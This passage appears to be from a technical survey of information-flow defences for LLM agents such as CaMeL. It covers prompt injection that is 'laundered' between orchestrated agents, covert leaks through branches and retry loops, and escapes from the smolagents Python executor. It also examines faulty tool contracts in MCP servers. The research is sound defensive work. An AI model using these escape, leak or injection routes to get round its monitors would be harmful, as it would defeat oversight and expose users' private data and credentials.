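Russo and Sabelfeld, in *Dynamic vs. Static Flow-Sensitive Security Analysis*, prove that this difficulty is general. If labels can change during a run, a monitor that observes only the code that runs must either miss some leaks or stop some programs that an analysis of the code beforehand would accept. Buiras, Stefan and Russo (2014), in *On Dynamic Flow-Sensitive Floating-Label Systems*, warn that adding changeable labels naively can open a high-bandwidth covert channel. The table shows what the main repairs do to the five-line program.

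| Repair | Secret is false | Secret is true | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| refuse to change a public variable inside a private branch | returns false, public | stops at the first `if` | stops some programs that leak nothing |
| mark the variable as partly leaked and continue | returns false, public | stops at the second `if` | a third kind of label, and some harmless programs still stop |
| raise the label of every variable that either branch could change | returns false, private | returns true, private | analysis of the code, and some labels that are too strict |

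*Efficient purely-dynamic information flow analysis* (Austin and Flanagan, 2009) describes a run-time check that guarantees noninterference without analyzing the code beforehand. The check stops the program instead of allowing certain updates inside private branches. This may reveal one bit, because an observer may notice that the program stopped. The check also stops some harmless programs. For example, if a program changes `y` inside a private branch and immediately sets it back to true, the result never depends on the secret, but the check still stops the run in which the branch executes.

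LLMbda uses this repair and extends it to the conversation with the model, which works like a variable because every prompt changes it. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, a program asks the model to remember that a value is false. If a secret is true, the program then tells the model to set the value to true. Finally, it asks for the value. The interpreter stops the run at the conditional prompt, because a private decision may not change a public conversation. The program could continue if the conversation were already private, but then all the model's later answers would be private too.

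**Marking partial leaks.** Austin and Flanagan's later scheme lets the program continue until it uses the marked variable in a sensitive operation, such as a branch. They prove that every run that finishes under the stricter check also finishes under this scheme. A programmer can avoid the remaining stops by declaring `y` private just before the second `if`.

Austin and Flanagan also propose inferring these declarations automatically. A web application would first run without guarantees while the system collected declarations, and enforcement would begin once new ones stopped appearing. This suits a program that many people run unchanged. CaMeL's planner writes a new program for each request, so the system would usually have no earlier runs of the same program to learn from.

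The monitor can instead receive information about the untaken branches, as Bello and Bonelli describe. CaMeL seems well suited to this because it has the complete plan before execution starts, and the plan is written in a restricted form of Python. The analysis would also have to cover tools in the untaken branch that could have written to stored data, so it would depend on those tools' contracts.

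An agent that picks one tool call at a time has no such program to analyse, because the model itself makes each choice. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) treats implicit influence on those choices as a separate problem from copying and paraphrasing text. Its tool, NeuroTaint, reconstructs both kinds of influence after the run, so it can help an investigator but cannot stop the call.

### Retries outside the interpreter

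When a plan written by CaMeL's planner fails, ordinary Python code around the interpreter requests another plan and runs it. Garby and colleagues point out that this outer loop carries no labels from one attempt to the next, although each new plan depends on error messages from the previous attempt.

Whether the runtime blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. Suppose a plan makes a forbidden call only if a private number exceeds 500. Anyone who can tell whether the runtime blocked the plan learns whether the number is above 500. Most information-flow systems tolerate one such bit per run, and so does the definition of noninterference that Garby and colleagues use. For a single run they prove the bound

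$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \le \frac{\text{div}(\mu) + \text{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

where $\Delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between $\mu$ and $\nu$, and div is the probability that a run does not finish. If the runtime blocks 2% of runs with one secret and 4% with another, $\Delta$ is at most 3%.

A retry loop removes the limit on the number of runs. With a different question each time, $k$ attempts can reveal up to $k$ bits. Fourteen well-chosen questions are enough to identify a four-digit code, because $2^{14}$ is 16,384, which exceeds the 10,000 possible codes.

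An uncompromised planner repairing a syntax error has no need for queries like these. The risk is greater if error messages can carry an attacker's text back to the planner. CaMeL censors the messages to limit their effect, but Garby and colleagues note that this censorship has no formal guarantee.

Moving the loop inside the labelled interpreter closes the gap, but once a failed attempt has read a web page, every later attempt is untrusted, including the plan that finally works. Garby and colleagues' agent, RANDORI, therefore tests and repairs its program in an artificial environment, where it can treat all tool results as trusted, before running it on real data. This also prevents a retry from repeating a real payment. However, the test phase does not detect label violations, and the agent does not retry after errors that appear only with real data.

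Tallam and Miller describe related leaks in CaMeL. If a program fetches a public page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's access log reveals the number, even though each request contains only public data. Errors and running times can also leak information. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one, and returning errors as ordinary values so that success and failure follow the same path. They do not report testing these measures on CaMeL.

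### Instructions passed between agents

Large tasks often involve an orchestrator, an agent that delegates work to more specialised agents. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a system is secure if every agent in it runs CaMeL. They built one with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, and told it to send a colleague a Slack message summarising some job applications. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

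The database agent and the orchestrator both followed their original plans, because their planner models never received the planted text. The orchestrator then inserted the summary into the notification agent's task message. An agent under CaMeL treats the message that starts its task as a trusted request from its user, so the notification agent's planner treated the planted instruction as part of its task and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

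They also prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Their theorem covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent calls the ones below it as tools. It assumes that users can ask any agent to pass one tool's result to another tool, as most useful systems would allow. If at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. An agent with a subordinate can pass the data down in an instruction, while an agent without one can return the data to its superior, which can put it into the next instruction.

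To measure the effect, they adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injection attacks, by splitting its tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks in each configuration. They switched off CaMeL's sink rules throughout, so the experiment tested only whether attackers could change the plans.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
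|---|---|---|---|
| none | 12.9% | 36.1% | 24.6% |
| CaMeL in each agent | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CaMeL with labels kept between agents | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With CaMeL in each agent, about nine attacks succeeded in 4,745 runs, all of them using boundary laundering. The rate is low partly because the attacks were weak. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any protection, and Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

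Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents a separate channel for data. Applied to a triage system with its own comment-writing agent, the change would look like this:

```python
# the summary becomes part of the instruction
comment_agent(f"Post this summary on the issue: {summary}")

# the summary travels separately, with its label
comment_agent("Post the summary provided.", {"summary": summary})
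```

The receiving planner gets only the instruction. Its program can fetch the summary at run time and pass it to a tool with its original label still attached. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter blocks any call whose instruction depends on a tool's output, so security does not rely on the planner using the right channel.

On 112 industrial tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the additional drop from multi-CaMeL was less than one point. Most of the drop therefore comes from planning before seeing the data, which CaMeL already requires, and comparatively little comes from keeping labels between agents.

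Multi-CaMeL still depends on the interpreter to track which text came from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that it inherits the untaken-branch flaw. It avoids the retry leak because it does not retry failed runs. They do not discuss string interpolation, which matters more here. If the interpreter dropped the label on `summary` in the first call above, the check on the instruction would pass, and the attacker's text would reach the next planner again.

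### Whether small leaks matter

Costa and colleagues argue that explicit secrecy, together with rules about which actions an agent may take, is enough to stop most practical prompt injections. An attacker who wants a particular action usually has to supply an instruction, an address or an amount, but a leak through a branch carries only a yes or a no.

That defence can apply only to leaks through control flow, such as the untaken branch and the retry loop. It does not cover string interpolation or boundary laundering, because both copy the attacker's text directly and so violate the integrity version of explicit secrecy as well as noninterference.

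How much those leaks damage integrity depends on what the branches do. Peters-Gill and colleagues call it "branch steering" when an attack uses untrusted data to pick between steps that the planner has already written. They do not count this as a violation, because the attacker cannot add a step. If the triage agent's plan marks each issue as a bug or a question, steering produces a wrong tag. If the plan merges a code change whenever the quarantined model classifies it as safe, steering can put the attacker's code into the project. In either case, the attacker needs to control only one bit. With correct labels, a sink rule could refuse the merge because the decision depended on untrusted data, but the untaken-branch flaw can hide that dependence.

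A plan can also contain so many branches that choosing between them gives full control of the agent. Garby and colleagues turned off CaMeL's sink rules and asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. In some runs, the planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so the file's contents could select any tool, and two injected attacks succeeded. The defence is therefore reasonable for integrity when a plan has a few harmless branches, which someone can check before the plan runs.

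It is much weaker for confidentiality, because one bit can be the whole secret, such as whether a company plans to lay people off. How much leaks beyond that bit depends largely on who controls the program. Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially unsafe with malicious code, because its author can choose which flows to exploit. CaMeL's planner normally writes its program from the user's request alone, so a leaking pattern would usually appear by accident and would be unlikely to transmit a whole file.

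Hostile text that a FIDES planner has inspected could lead it to choose between two apparently harmless public requests according to the contents of a private file, and to repeat this, leaking one bit each time. If the tool that makes the requests has no sink rule, explicit secrecy permits the leak, because each request, considered apart from the choice to make it, reveals nothing private. Costa and colleagues mention website analytics as one place where an attacker could see such requests.

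To close this channel, an operator can treat every tool as a sink if outsiders can observe its use, and refuse calls to it from a private context. The agent then can't access public websites after reading a private file unless somebody approves the request.

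## Escapes from the interpreter

In an escape, a program gets out of the CaMeL interpreter and reaches the host, which is the Python process around the interpreter and the machine beneath it. The program can then open files and network connections without calling a tool, so no check takes place. It can also overwrite the labels and the sink rules, because these are Python objects in the same process. An escape is worse than a wrong label on a string, because an interpreter that mislabels a string still controls which tools run. The program can still do only what its restricted language permits, and a sink rule still runs before each call, even if it relies on a false label.

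For the triage agent, a mislabelled file path might let an attacker choose which file `write_file` changes. An escape from the interpreter would give the attacker the agent's GitHub credentials and everything else the process can read, even if every label were correct. The first premise of the security argument is that nothing can tamper with the check, and this holds only if the interpreter confines the programs it runs.

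### The smolagents executor

Researchers have documented several escapes from smolagents, an open-source library from the AI company Hugging Face for agents that write their actions as Python code. The library does not track labels, but its custom interpreter, LocalPythonExecutor, works much like CaMeL's. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution* explains that the executor parses the model's code into a syntax tree and executes it one operation at a time. It blocks imports that the developer has not authorised, limits the number of operations, and raises an error for any operation not defined in the interpreter.

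Three escapes have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Severity scores run from 0 to 10.

| Entry | Cause | Versions listed as affected | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-5120 | permitted modules and functions gave access to the host | 1.14.0 only, or all before 1.17.0 | 7.6 or 9.9 | 1.17.0 |
| CVE-2025-9959 | incomplete checks on attributes that expose an object's internals | all before 1.21.0 | 7.6 | 1.21.0 |
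| CVE-2026-4963 | the previous fix was incomplete | 1.25.0.dev0 | 6.3 or 10.0 | no version listed |

The two descriptions of the first flaw come from different records in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) gives the lower score and lists only version 1.14.0, while *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), from the Python community's advisories, gives the higher score and lists every earlier version too. A developer running 1.16.1 would appear safe under the first record but critically exposed under the second.

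Both records rate the direct damage the same. The scores differ because the lower one is based on the assumptions that the attack requires some action by a person and that the damage stays within the vulnerable component. Either score could be right, depending on the deployment. The lower one fits a developer who starts each run by hand on a spare machine better than it fits a company whose agent reads incoming email unattended on a server full of credentials.

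The second flaw involved Python's "dunder" attributes, which have names that begin and end with double underscores and often expose an object's internals. According to JFrog's *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), the executor checked these attributes incompletely, and an attacker would need a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Version 1.21.0 blocked dunder calls, but Hugging Face warned in the announcement that the executor was still not fully isolated.

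About seven months later, GCVE's *CVE-2026-4963* (2026) listed the repair as incomplete. The flaw remained in the code that handles function calls, `with` blocks and combined assignments such as `x += 1`. VulDB, the company that registered the flaw, scored it 6.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 10.0 on the same scale. According to the GCVE record, the vendor did not respond to the disclosure, and Kodem's *CVE-2026-4963* lists no fixed version.

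Hugging Face no longer presents the executor as a defence. Its documentation for version 1.13 called the executor a first layer of security, but acknowledged that no local Python sandbox is completely secure. The project description *smolagents 1.25.0* (Roucher, 2026) states that the executor "is not a security boundary" and that developers should not run untrusted code in it. It recommends a container, a cloud sandbox or a WebAssembly sandbox instead. This in effect removes the executor from the trusted computing base and adds the outer sandbox. A label-enforcing runtime cannot make this change as easily, because its interpreter also carries the labels.

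A developer can open the same hole by authorising a library, even if the interpreter has no bugs. Williams (2025) points out in *Autonomous AI Agents* that the data libraries numpy and pandas can read and write files, so authorising them gives the agent access to the disk. Hugging Face's course on agents, with over 100,000 users enrolled, authorised both without a warning. In Williams's tests, suitably worded prompts got an agent to read and write code files on the host, though not every time. An attacker who can overwrite the agent's source code controls its next run. The same caution applies to any library added to CaMeL's plan language.

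### Why Python is hard to restrict from within

Python lets a running program inspect itself, a feature called reflection. A program can take an ordinary value, look up its type, and follow links from there to other objects loaded in the process, including ones that start programs or open files. An interpreter written in Python usually represents the restricted program's values as ordinary Python objects, which have these links. The interpreter must therefore block every path from a harmless object to a dangerous one, because an attacker can escape through any path left open.

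Some of these paths are easy to overlook. Python's `random` module holds a reference to the `os` module, so permitting `random` can also expose `os`. Python also calls dunder methods that the program never names. A `with` block calls one on entry and another on exit, and `x += 1` can call one too. A filter that looks only for forbidden names in the code would miss these calls, which may be why the repair of CVE-2025-9959 was incomplete in the parts of the executor that handle these statements.

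The smolagents developers added one safeguard after another. In an earlier release, the executor inspected every value an operation returned and blocked dangerous functions and modules, but Hugging Face warned that local execution is never completely safe. Python's core developers had a similar experience with the language's own restricted execution module, which they disabled in 2003 because it had security holes they could not readily fix.

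CaMeL uses a restricted dialect of Python, but Tallam and Miller list reflection among the problematic features it inherits. They would permit only simple function calls and leave reflection out of the language, so there would be no escapes through reflection to block.

### Who can influence the code

An attacker can escape only through a program that the interpreter runs, so the risk depends largely on who can influence that program. In smolagents, the model writes each snippet with earlier outputs in its context, so a web page fetched in one step can affect the code written in the next. If a prompt injection in that page succeeds, the attacker can exploit any interpreter flaw that the model can be induced to trigger with its Python code.

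CaMeL's planner finishes writing the program before any tool returns data, so the attacker mainly supplies values. Python code planted in that data stays a string unless something executes it. An interpreter flaw therefore helps the attacker only if a hostile value can trigger it during an operation the planner included in the program.

| Interpreter flaw | Code written after reading untrusted data | Plan written beforehand |
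|---|---|---|
| reflection leads to the host | the attacker can ask for the necessary code | only if the plan uses the attacker's text as an attribute name or a formatting template, for example |
| a permitted library gives access to files | the attacker can ask for the call | only if the plan calls the library and lets untrusted data choose the path |
| a bug in parsing or converting a value | reachable | reachable |
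| a huge value exhausts memory or time | reachable | reachable |
| a code pattern loses a label | the attacker can ask for the pattern | only if the plan happens to contain it |

Planning first therefore makes the kind of flaw that smolagents had much less dangerous. It protects less against bugs in ordinary data handling, including those in libraries that the interpreter uses to read a document or a date.

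The protection also disappears whenever an attacker's text reaches the planner. This can happen through error messages in CaMeL's retry loop or through instructions passed between agents, as described in the previous section. Tallam and Miller add that phishing or a chat message can persuade a user to paste a crafted prompt into their request, which then shapes the plan. Planning first also doesn't help if the planner model is compromised, a risk that Hugging Face considers extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure.

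FIDES avoids most of the problem because its planner proposes one structured tool call at a time and does not write a program that an interpreter must confine. However, any tool that runs code needs the same scrutiny as an interpreter.

### The status of CaMeL's released code

Google published the code for CaMeL so that others could reproduce the paper's experiments. The interpreter may contain bugs and may not be fully secure, according to SourcePulse's *camel-prompt-injection*, a catalogue entry that summarises the project's notice. Google plans no maintenance, support or bug fixes, and its vulnerability rewards programme does not cover the code.

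This is a reasonable way to release research code, but it leaves a lot of work to anyone who builds a product on it. A company that copies the interpreter also copies the string-formatting and untaken-branch flaws and has to fix them itself. If someone finds an escape, the company cannot expect a corrected version from Google. Automated tools that check a product's components against published advisories may report nothing, especially if the company has renamed or modified the code.

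A lack of published escapes from CaMeL would be weak evidence that none exist. People look for flaws in smolagents partly because it is widely used and because huntr, a platform that pays for vulnerability reports, covers it. Huntr's *huggingface / smolagents* listing includes two reports of escapes from the executor dated 30 July 2025, both marked as duplicates, so several people had evidently found the same problems independently. People have no such incentive to examine CaMeL's code, and whoever adopts it would have to pay for the search for flaws.

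### AI-assisted audits of interpreters

Searching for such flaws has become much easier. PHP, the language behind an estimated 70% of websites, has been in use for three decades and has had professional review. In 2024, the security firm Quarkslab spent about two months auditing its interpreter. heise's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the auditors found 27 vulnerabilities but judged the code positively overall. The budget limited the audit to the most critical components, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025).

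In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two more critical flaws, which let an attacker run code on a server without logging in (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models (Constantin, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). OpenAI said AI had found the problem before attackers did, but the lead was short. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, and several security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026).

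An attacker on the internet can only send requests to a PHP program that the website's developers wrote in advance, and CaMeL's attacker is in much the same position. The PHP flaws show that hostile values alone can be enough to take over a trusted program. PHP's interpreter is far larger than CaMeL's and is written in C, which makes some kinds of error more likely. But CaMeL's interpreter runs on the standard Python interpreter, which is also large and written in C, and a flaw there would matter just as much.

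Auditing a few thousand lines of interpreter code is a small job for a current model, so a company that ships a copy of CaMeL's interpreter should do it before each release. These audits help when maintainers act on the results. If nobody maintains the copy, an attacker can run the same audit and find flaws that nobody will fix.

### A sandbox around the interpreter

The standard response is to assume that the interpreter will fail and run it inside a container or virtual machine. In the remote set-up that Hugging Face describes, the library sends the sandbox the agent's state at the start of a run, then each piece of generated code, and gets back only the output. Calls to the language model, and the credentials for them, stay outside the sandbox. A program that escapes the interpreter is still inside a disposable sandbox with limited memory, disk space and network access, and cannot reach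 the host's files.

The sandbox needs its own network rules. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-2654* (2026) describes another flaw in the smolagents executor, which let attackers use its web-request functions to make the server send requests on their behalf (server-side request forgery). A container does little to stop this if it can still contact a company's internal services.

The channel from the sandbox back to the host must also be safe. Until version 1.25.0, smolagents exchanged values with remote sandboxes in pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program decodes it. Aikido (2026) warns that a crafted value could run code in the process that decoded it, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-543* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0. A hijacked sandbox could therefore have attacked the host. Smolagents now uses JSON, which carries only data, and turns pickle off by default, as Hugging Face's *Python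 code executors* documents.

Even a perfect sandbox does not restore the label guarantee. Tallam and Miller point out that operating-system sandboxes contain damage but do not stop the misuse of permitted functions. If the sandbox allows email, hijacked code can email private data. Suppose an operator puts the triage agent's runtime in one container, including the labels, the sink rules and the GitHub credentials. A program that escapes the interpreter can then post the secrets file as a comment, and the container will allow the request because the agent needs access to GitHub.

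A safer design keeps the sink rules and credentials outside the sandbox, whose only connection is a channel for requesting tool calls. A program that escapes the interpreter then cannot bypass the check. It can still send false labels, so the monitor outside must ignore labels from the sandbox and compute its own. The safe choice is the join of the labels of everything that has entered the sandbox, as it is for a language model's context in a plain agent loop.

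Once the plan has read a stranger's issue and a private file, the monitor therefore blocks `write_file` and `post_comment`, even for a harmless comment based only on the issue. This loses the precise labels that CaMeL's interpreter was built to provide. An operator can recover some of that precision by running parts of the plan in separate sandboxes, so that the part that drafts the comment never receives the private file.

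## What the runtime assumes about tool code

Even an interpreter without bugs can produce false labels, because it relies entirely on a tool's contract to determine what the tool reads and writes. The third premise of the security argument is that tools do only what their contracts specify. An honest tool author can break this premise by leaving something out of the contract, by writing a bug, or by letting the tool accept arguments that make it do more than the operator realised it could.

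### The contents of a contract

Costa and colleagues model a tool as a function on a shared store of data, which stands for everything that tools can touch, such as files, mailboxes, databases and websites. A call takes the store $d$ and some arguments, and produces a result and a possibly changed store $d'$:

$$f : (d, \text{args}) \mapsto (d', \text{result})$$

The runtime does not look inside $f$. It relies on two lists in the contract: $R(f)$, the items the tool may read, and $W(f)$, the items it may write. As explained earlier, the result gets the join of the labels on the decision to call the tool, the arguments and everything in $R(f)$. Anything that could end up in the result could also end up in an item the tool writes, so the runtime gives the same label to everything in $W(f)$:

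$$\tau'(x) = \ell_{\text{result}} \text{ for each } x \in W(f)$$

Here $\tau'(x)$ is the label on item $x$ after the call, which replaces its earlier label $\tau(x)$.

The rule is safe because it assumes that every listed input influenced every output. It can't account for the influence of an input missing from $R(f)$. If $W(f)$ omits a file that the tool changes, the file keeps its old label despite its new contents.

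Extra entries in $W(f)$ can be dangerous because the new label replaces the old one, whereas extra entries in $R(f)$ only make labels stricter. Suppose a notes file contains private text, and an agent in a public context calls a tool that appends the word "done". If $R(f)$ is empty, the runtime marks the whole file as public, including the private text. The file's final contents depend on its earlier contents, so the contract must also list the file in $R(f)$. The same applies to any item that a tool overwrites only partly or only sometimes. A runtime could avoid the problem by joining the new label with the old one, but then a file's label could never become less restrictive, even after a tool replaced all its contents.

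### Untrusted text in a shared cache

Suppose the triage agent has two more tools. `fetch_page` downloads a web page and keeps a copy in a cache. `lookup_docs` checks the same cache first, then returns project documentation. The cache starts out trusted and public.

The agent fetches a page that an attacker wrote. The runtime correctly labels the result (untrusted, public) and hides it from the planner model, so the context stays trusted. Later, a documentation lookup matches the cached page. Whether the runtime then allows a call to `write_file` depends on both contracts.

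| Cache in $W$ of `fetch_page` | Cache in $R$ of `lookup_docs` | Label on the cache | Label on the lookup result | `write_file` after reading the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| listed | listed | untrusted | untrusted | blocked |
| missing | listed | trusted | trusted | allowed |
| listed | missing | untrusted | trusted | allowed |

A single omission in either contract is enough to cause the problem. A tester who examined `fetch_page` alone would see the right label on its result and could easily miss the problem. If the cache outlasts the run, the runtime has to save the labels in $\tau$ along with it. *SPA* saves labels with the results it stores between requests, but it cannot track a cache inside a tool.

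*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example for confidentiality. One tool sends messages and may handle private data, while another returns sent messages and labels them public. If the agent sends a private message to its own user and reads it back, the text now has a public label. The RTBAS runtime tracks labels and asks the user to approve calls that violate its policy. It labels the messages in the conversation but not the data that tools store, so it cannot track the text once it is in the mailbox. Zhong and colleagues therefore require the tools themselves to respect the policy, and warn that their side effects could otherwise create a "backdoor" around it. In this example, each tool works as its author intended, and the leak appears only when an agent uses them together.

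### A search that sends its query elsewhere

A tool can also leak data without storing anything on the operator's machines. Suppose the agent reads a private file and then searches for a customer's name that it found there. The search tool is nominally read-only, so its contract has an empty $W(f)$ and the operator has given it no sink rule, but it forwards each query to an outside search service. The runtime allows the call and correctly labels the result private because the argument was private, but by then the outside service has the name.

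The operator has to treat the tool as a sink and apply the permitted-flow rule, so that a query goes out only if the service is among the query's permitted readers. Adding the service's log to $W(f)$ would not be enough, because marking the log as private in the runtime doesn't change who can read it on somebody else's machine. An accurate label is enough for the cache, because the cached text has to pass another check before it can do harm.

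Undeclared effects are fairly common in published tools. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They flagged 1,907 tools, or about 10%, as mismatches. In about a quarter of these, the main fault was an undeclared side effect. Their example is a weather tool that also saves the city in a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A developer might well consider all of this ordinary product work.

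Not every mismatch threatens the labels. The most common fault, at 35% of the flagged cases, was a description that overstated what the code did. But the detector missed some cases, and 2,170 tools had no description to compare. Shi, Zhang and colleagues checked 400 verdicts by hand and found errors in 8 of 200 tools judged inconsistent and 5 of 200 judged consistent. If those rates hold for all 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, about 2,200, or 13%, are inconsistent.

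An accurate tool description may still be too vague to serve as a contract. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,856 tools from 100 servers and found that 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function. For example, "Search the documentation" can be accurate but omit that the tool shares a cache with a web downloader. Anyone writing contracts for such tools usually has to read the code.

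### Vulnerabilities in honest tools

A contract can describe exactly what the author intended and still be false because of a bug. Until December 2025, the MCP project's own Git server had an argument injection bug. Its tools for comparing and switching between versions passed their arguments directly to the Git command-line program. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025), Git could interpret some of these arguments as command options, which let an attacker overwrite files. The repaired code rejects arguments that begin with a hyphen and checks that the rest refer to something that exists in the repository. NVD gives 2025.12.17 as the fixed version, but GitLab's advisory database gives 2025.12.18, so the later version is the safer choice.

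Comparing two versions should only read data, so a sensible contract for that tool has an empty $W(f)$, and an operator would see little reason to give it a sink rule. The bug in effect extended $W(f)$ to every file the server process could write. For the triage agent, the dangerous value could come from a stranger's issue. The runtime would correctly label it untrusted but still pass it on, because no rule checked the label.

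A bug can extend $R(f)$ too. Markdownify is an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown. Shi, Fu and colleagues describe a flaw in its web page tool, which checked only that the address was not empty, so an attacker could make it fetch pages from inside the server's own network. If the contract lists only the public web, the runtime labels an internal page as public, and `post_comment` may publish it. The maintainers restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out that the new check came from another project and had the same weaknesses.

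These are typical cases. Shi, Fu and colleagues collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers and found that in 81% of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation. Labels could prevent many such attacks if the operator required trusted arguments even for read-only tools. But a triage agent could then no longer look up a branch or web page mentioned in a stranger's bug report, and such lookups are a large part of its job.

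Shi, Fu and colleagues instead add security warnings to the tool descriptions and have the model reconsider each call before making it. With these changes, about one of 792 malicious prompts succeeded. They also find that maintainers are slow to respond to reports, so this is a useful stopgap, but it works only if the model follows the warnings.

### Arguments that can do too much

A shell tool runs whatever command it receives, so it is working as documented even if the command reads a password file and sends it to a server. An accurate contract would have to list everything the process can reach in both $R(f)$ and $W(f)$. Any result would then probably be untrusted and private, and every call would count as a use of a sink. This is sound, but the agent could hardly use the tool after reading anything sensitive.

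*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) explains that a narrower rule, such as one that allows commands beginning with `git`, fails because Git's options, configuration and helper programs can determine what code runs and where data goes, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options. A rule meant to allow reading a repository's history therefore allows input that is closer to a small programming language.

The MCP project's Git server also had a milder case. Its tool for creating repositories worked on any directory the server could reach, so one call could let all the server's other tools read and write there. According to GitLab, the maintainers removed the tool because they intended the server only for existing repositories.

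| Fault | Source of the error | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| incomplete contract | the contract omits something the code does by design | correct the contract and add a sink rule if data leaves |
| vulnerability | the code does something its author did not intend | fix the code |
| overly powerful argument | the tool accepts more than the operator's rule foresaw | replace the tool with several narrower ones |

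### Confining the tool

All these repairs require someone to notice the fault first. The alternative is to confine the tool, so that the operating system or the runtime stops it from exceeding its contract. SPA, for example, can run a tool in a throwaway container with no network access, a read-only file system, an unprivileged account and a time limit. The tool receives a structured request and returns a structured answer. It can read only the files in the container and can't change them. In such a container, the bug in the Git server could not have overwritten a file, and the search tool could not have forwarded its query.

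Many useful tools need the network, though. The operator can restrict `read_issue` to connections with GitHub, but the operating system can't easily tell whether an encrypted request reads an issue or posts a comment. A read-only access token solves this problem, because GitHub will then reject the comment. The general approach is to enforce each limit in a component that can recognise the operation being limited.

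Agent libOS applies this approach within the runtime. It manages agents much as an operating system manages programs. Its built-in tools must use the runtime's own functions to reach files, repositories and remote services. The runtime maintains the labels, and the host application keeps a registry of how sensitive the data sent to each sink may be. The model cannot make a web address trusted by declaring it so in an argument, and a sink missing from the registry can receive only data of normal sensitivity.

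Before data with label $\ell$ goes to sink $s$ through operation $r$, the runtime checks a condition that in simplified form is

$$\bigl(\text{clear}(s, \ell) \lor \text{release}\bigr) \;\land\; \text{integrity}(\ell) \succeq \text{minIntegrity}(r)$$

A sink is *clear* for a kind of data if the registry allows it to receive that data. A *release* is a person's permission for one exact transfer. The data must also be at least as trustworthy as the operation requires, and no release can override this requirement. A separate check determines whether the agent may perform the operation, so permission to use a repository does not include permission to send secrets to it.

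Agent libOS replaces free-form Git commands with specific operations on one fixed repository. The model can't supply a web address, change the configuration or pass arbitrary options. When an operation takes file paths, the runtime marks where the options end, so Git can't parse a file name as an option. The runtime treats a push as sending data to one particular remote repository, which must be cleared to receive it. This design prevents both the overly powerful arguments and the kind of injection found in the MCP project's server, but it also leaves out many Git features.

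Zhang tested the runtime on 33 scripted tasks. None of the 119 effects it carried out was unauthorised, whereas 20 of the 29 effects carried out by a plain wrapper around the tools were. The wrapper was a deliberately simple baseline, and the scripts mostly tested operations that the runtime controls. The result is therefore good evidence that the checks work when calls reach them, but not that arbitrary tool code is safe to install.

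### What confinement cannot check

Agent libOS still relies on contracts, in which developers declare whether each operation brings data in, sends data out, does both or does neither. The runtime does not infer this from the code, so if a developer declares the search tool as only bringing data in, its queries can skip the sink check. Local MCP servers are a further gap because they run as ordinary programs under the host's account and can open files and connections that the runtime does not detect. Zhang recommends running them in a container or virtual machine where this is a concern.

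A confined tool can also misuse the access it legitimately has. A search tool allowed to contact only one search service can put a private document in its query, unless the runtime checks the label on everything the tool receives. A database tool can return the wrong customer's record from a table it is allowed to read. In both cases, the operating system can check that the connection or file is permitted, but it cannot determine which label the returned data should have. The runtime also cannot stop a cleared service from storing the data it receives or passing it on.

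If a tool keeps state between calls, the runtime can treat it like a sandboxed interpreter and label each result with the join of the labels of everything that has entered the tool's container. One private query would then make all later results private, so it helps to start a fresh container for each call. The runtime can't do any of this for the internals of a server that a vendor runs on its own machines, so the safe contract treats every argument as data sent to the vendor and every result as untrusted.

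## Wrong and missing labels on tools and their outputs

A tool can satisfy its contract and still return data with the wrong label. When `read_issue` labels an issue (untrusted, public), the label means that outsiders could have influenced the text and that anyone may read it. The runtime cannot check whether this is true because it receives only the text and the label, neither of which establishes who wrote the text or who may read it.

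The fourth premise of the security argument is that source labels are either correct or too strict. The fifth is that the sink rules express the policy people intended. Both depend on people's judgements about particular data, so correct code cannot make up for a mistake in either.

### Labels that are too strict or too lax

Let $\ell$ be the label that a tool attaches and $\ell^*$ the label that the data should have. The fourth premise holds if

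$$\ell^* \sqsubseteq \ell$$

The attached label must restrict the data at least as much as the correct one. A label can also be too strict in one part and too lenient in the other. If a tool labels a trusted, private customer record (untrusted, public), the agent needlessly loses `write_file` and can publish the record.

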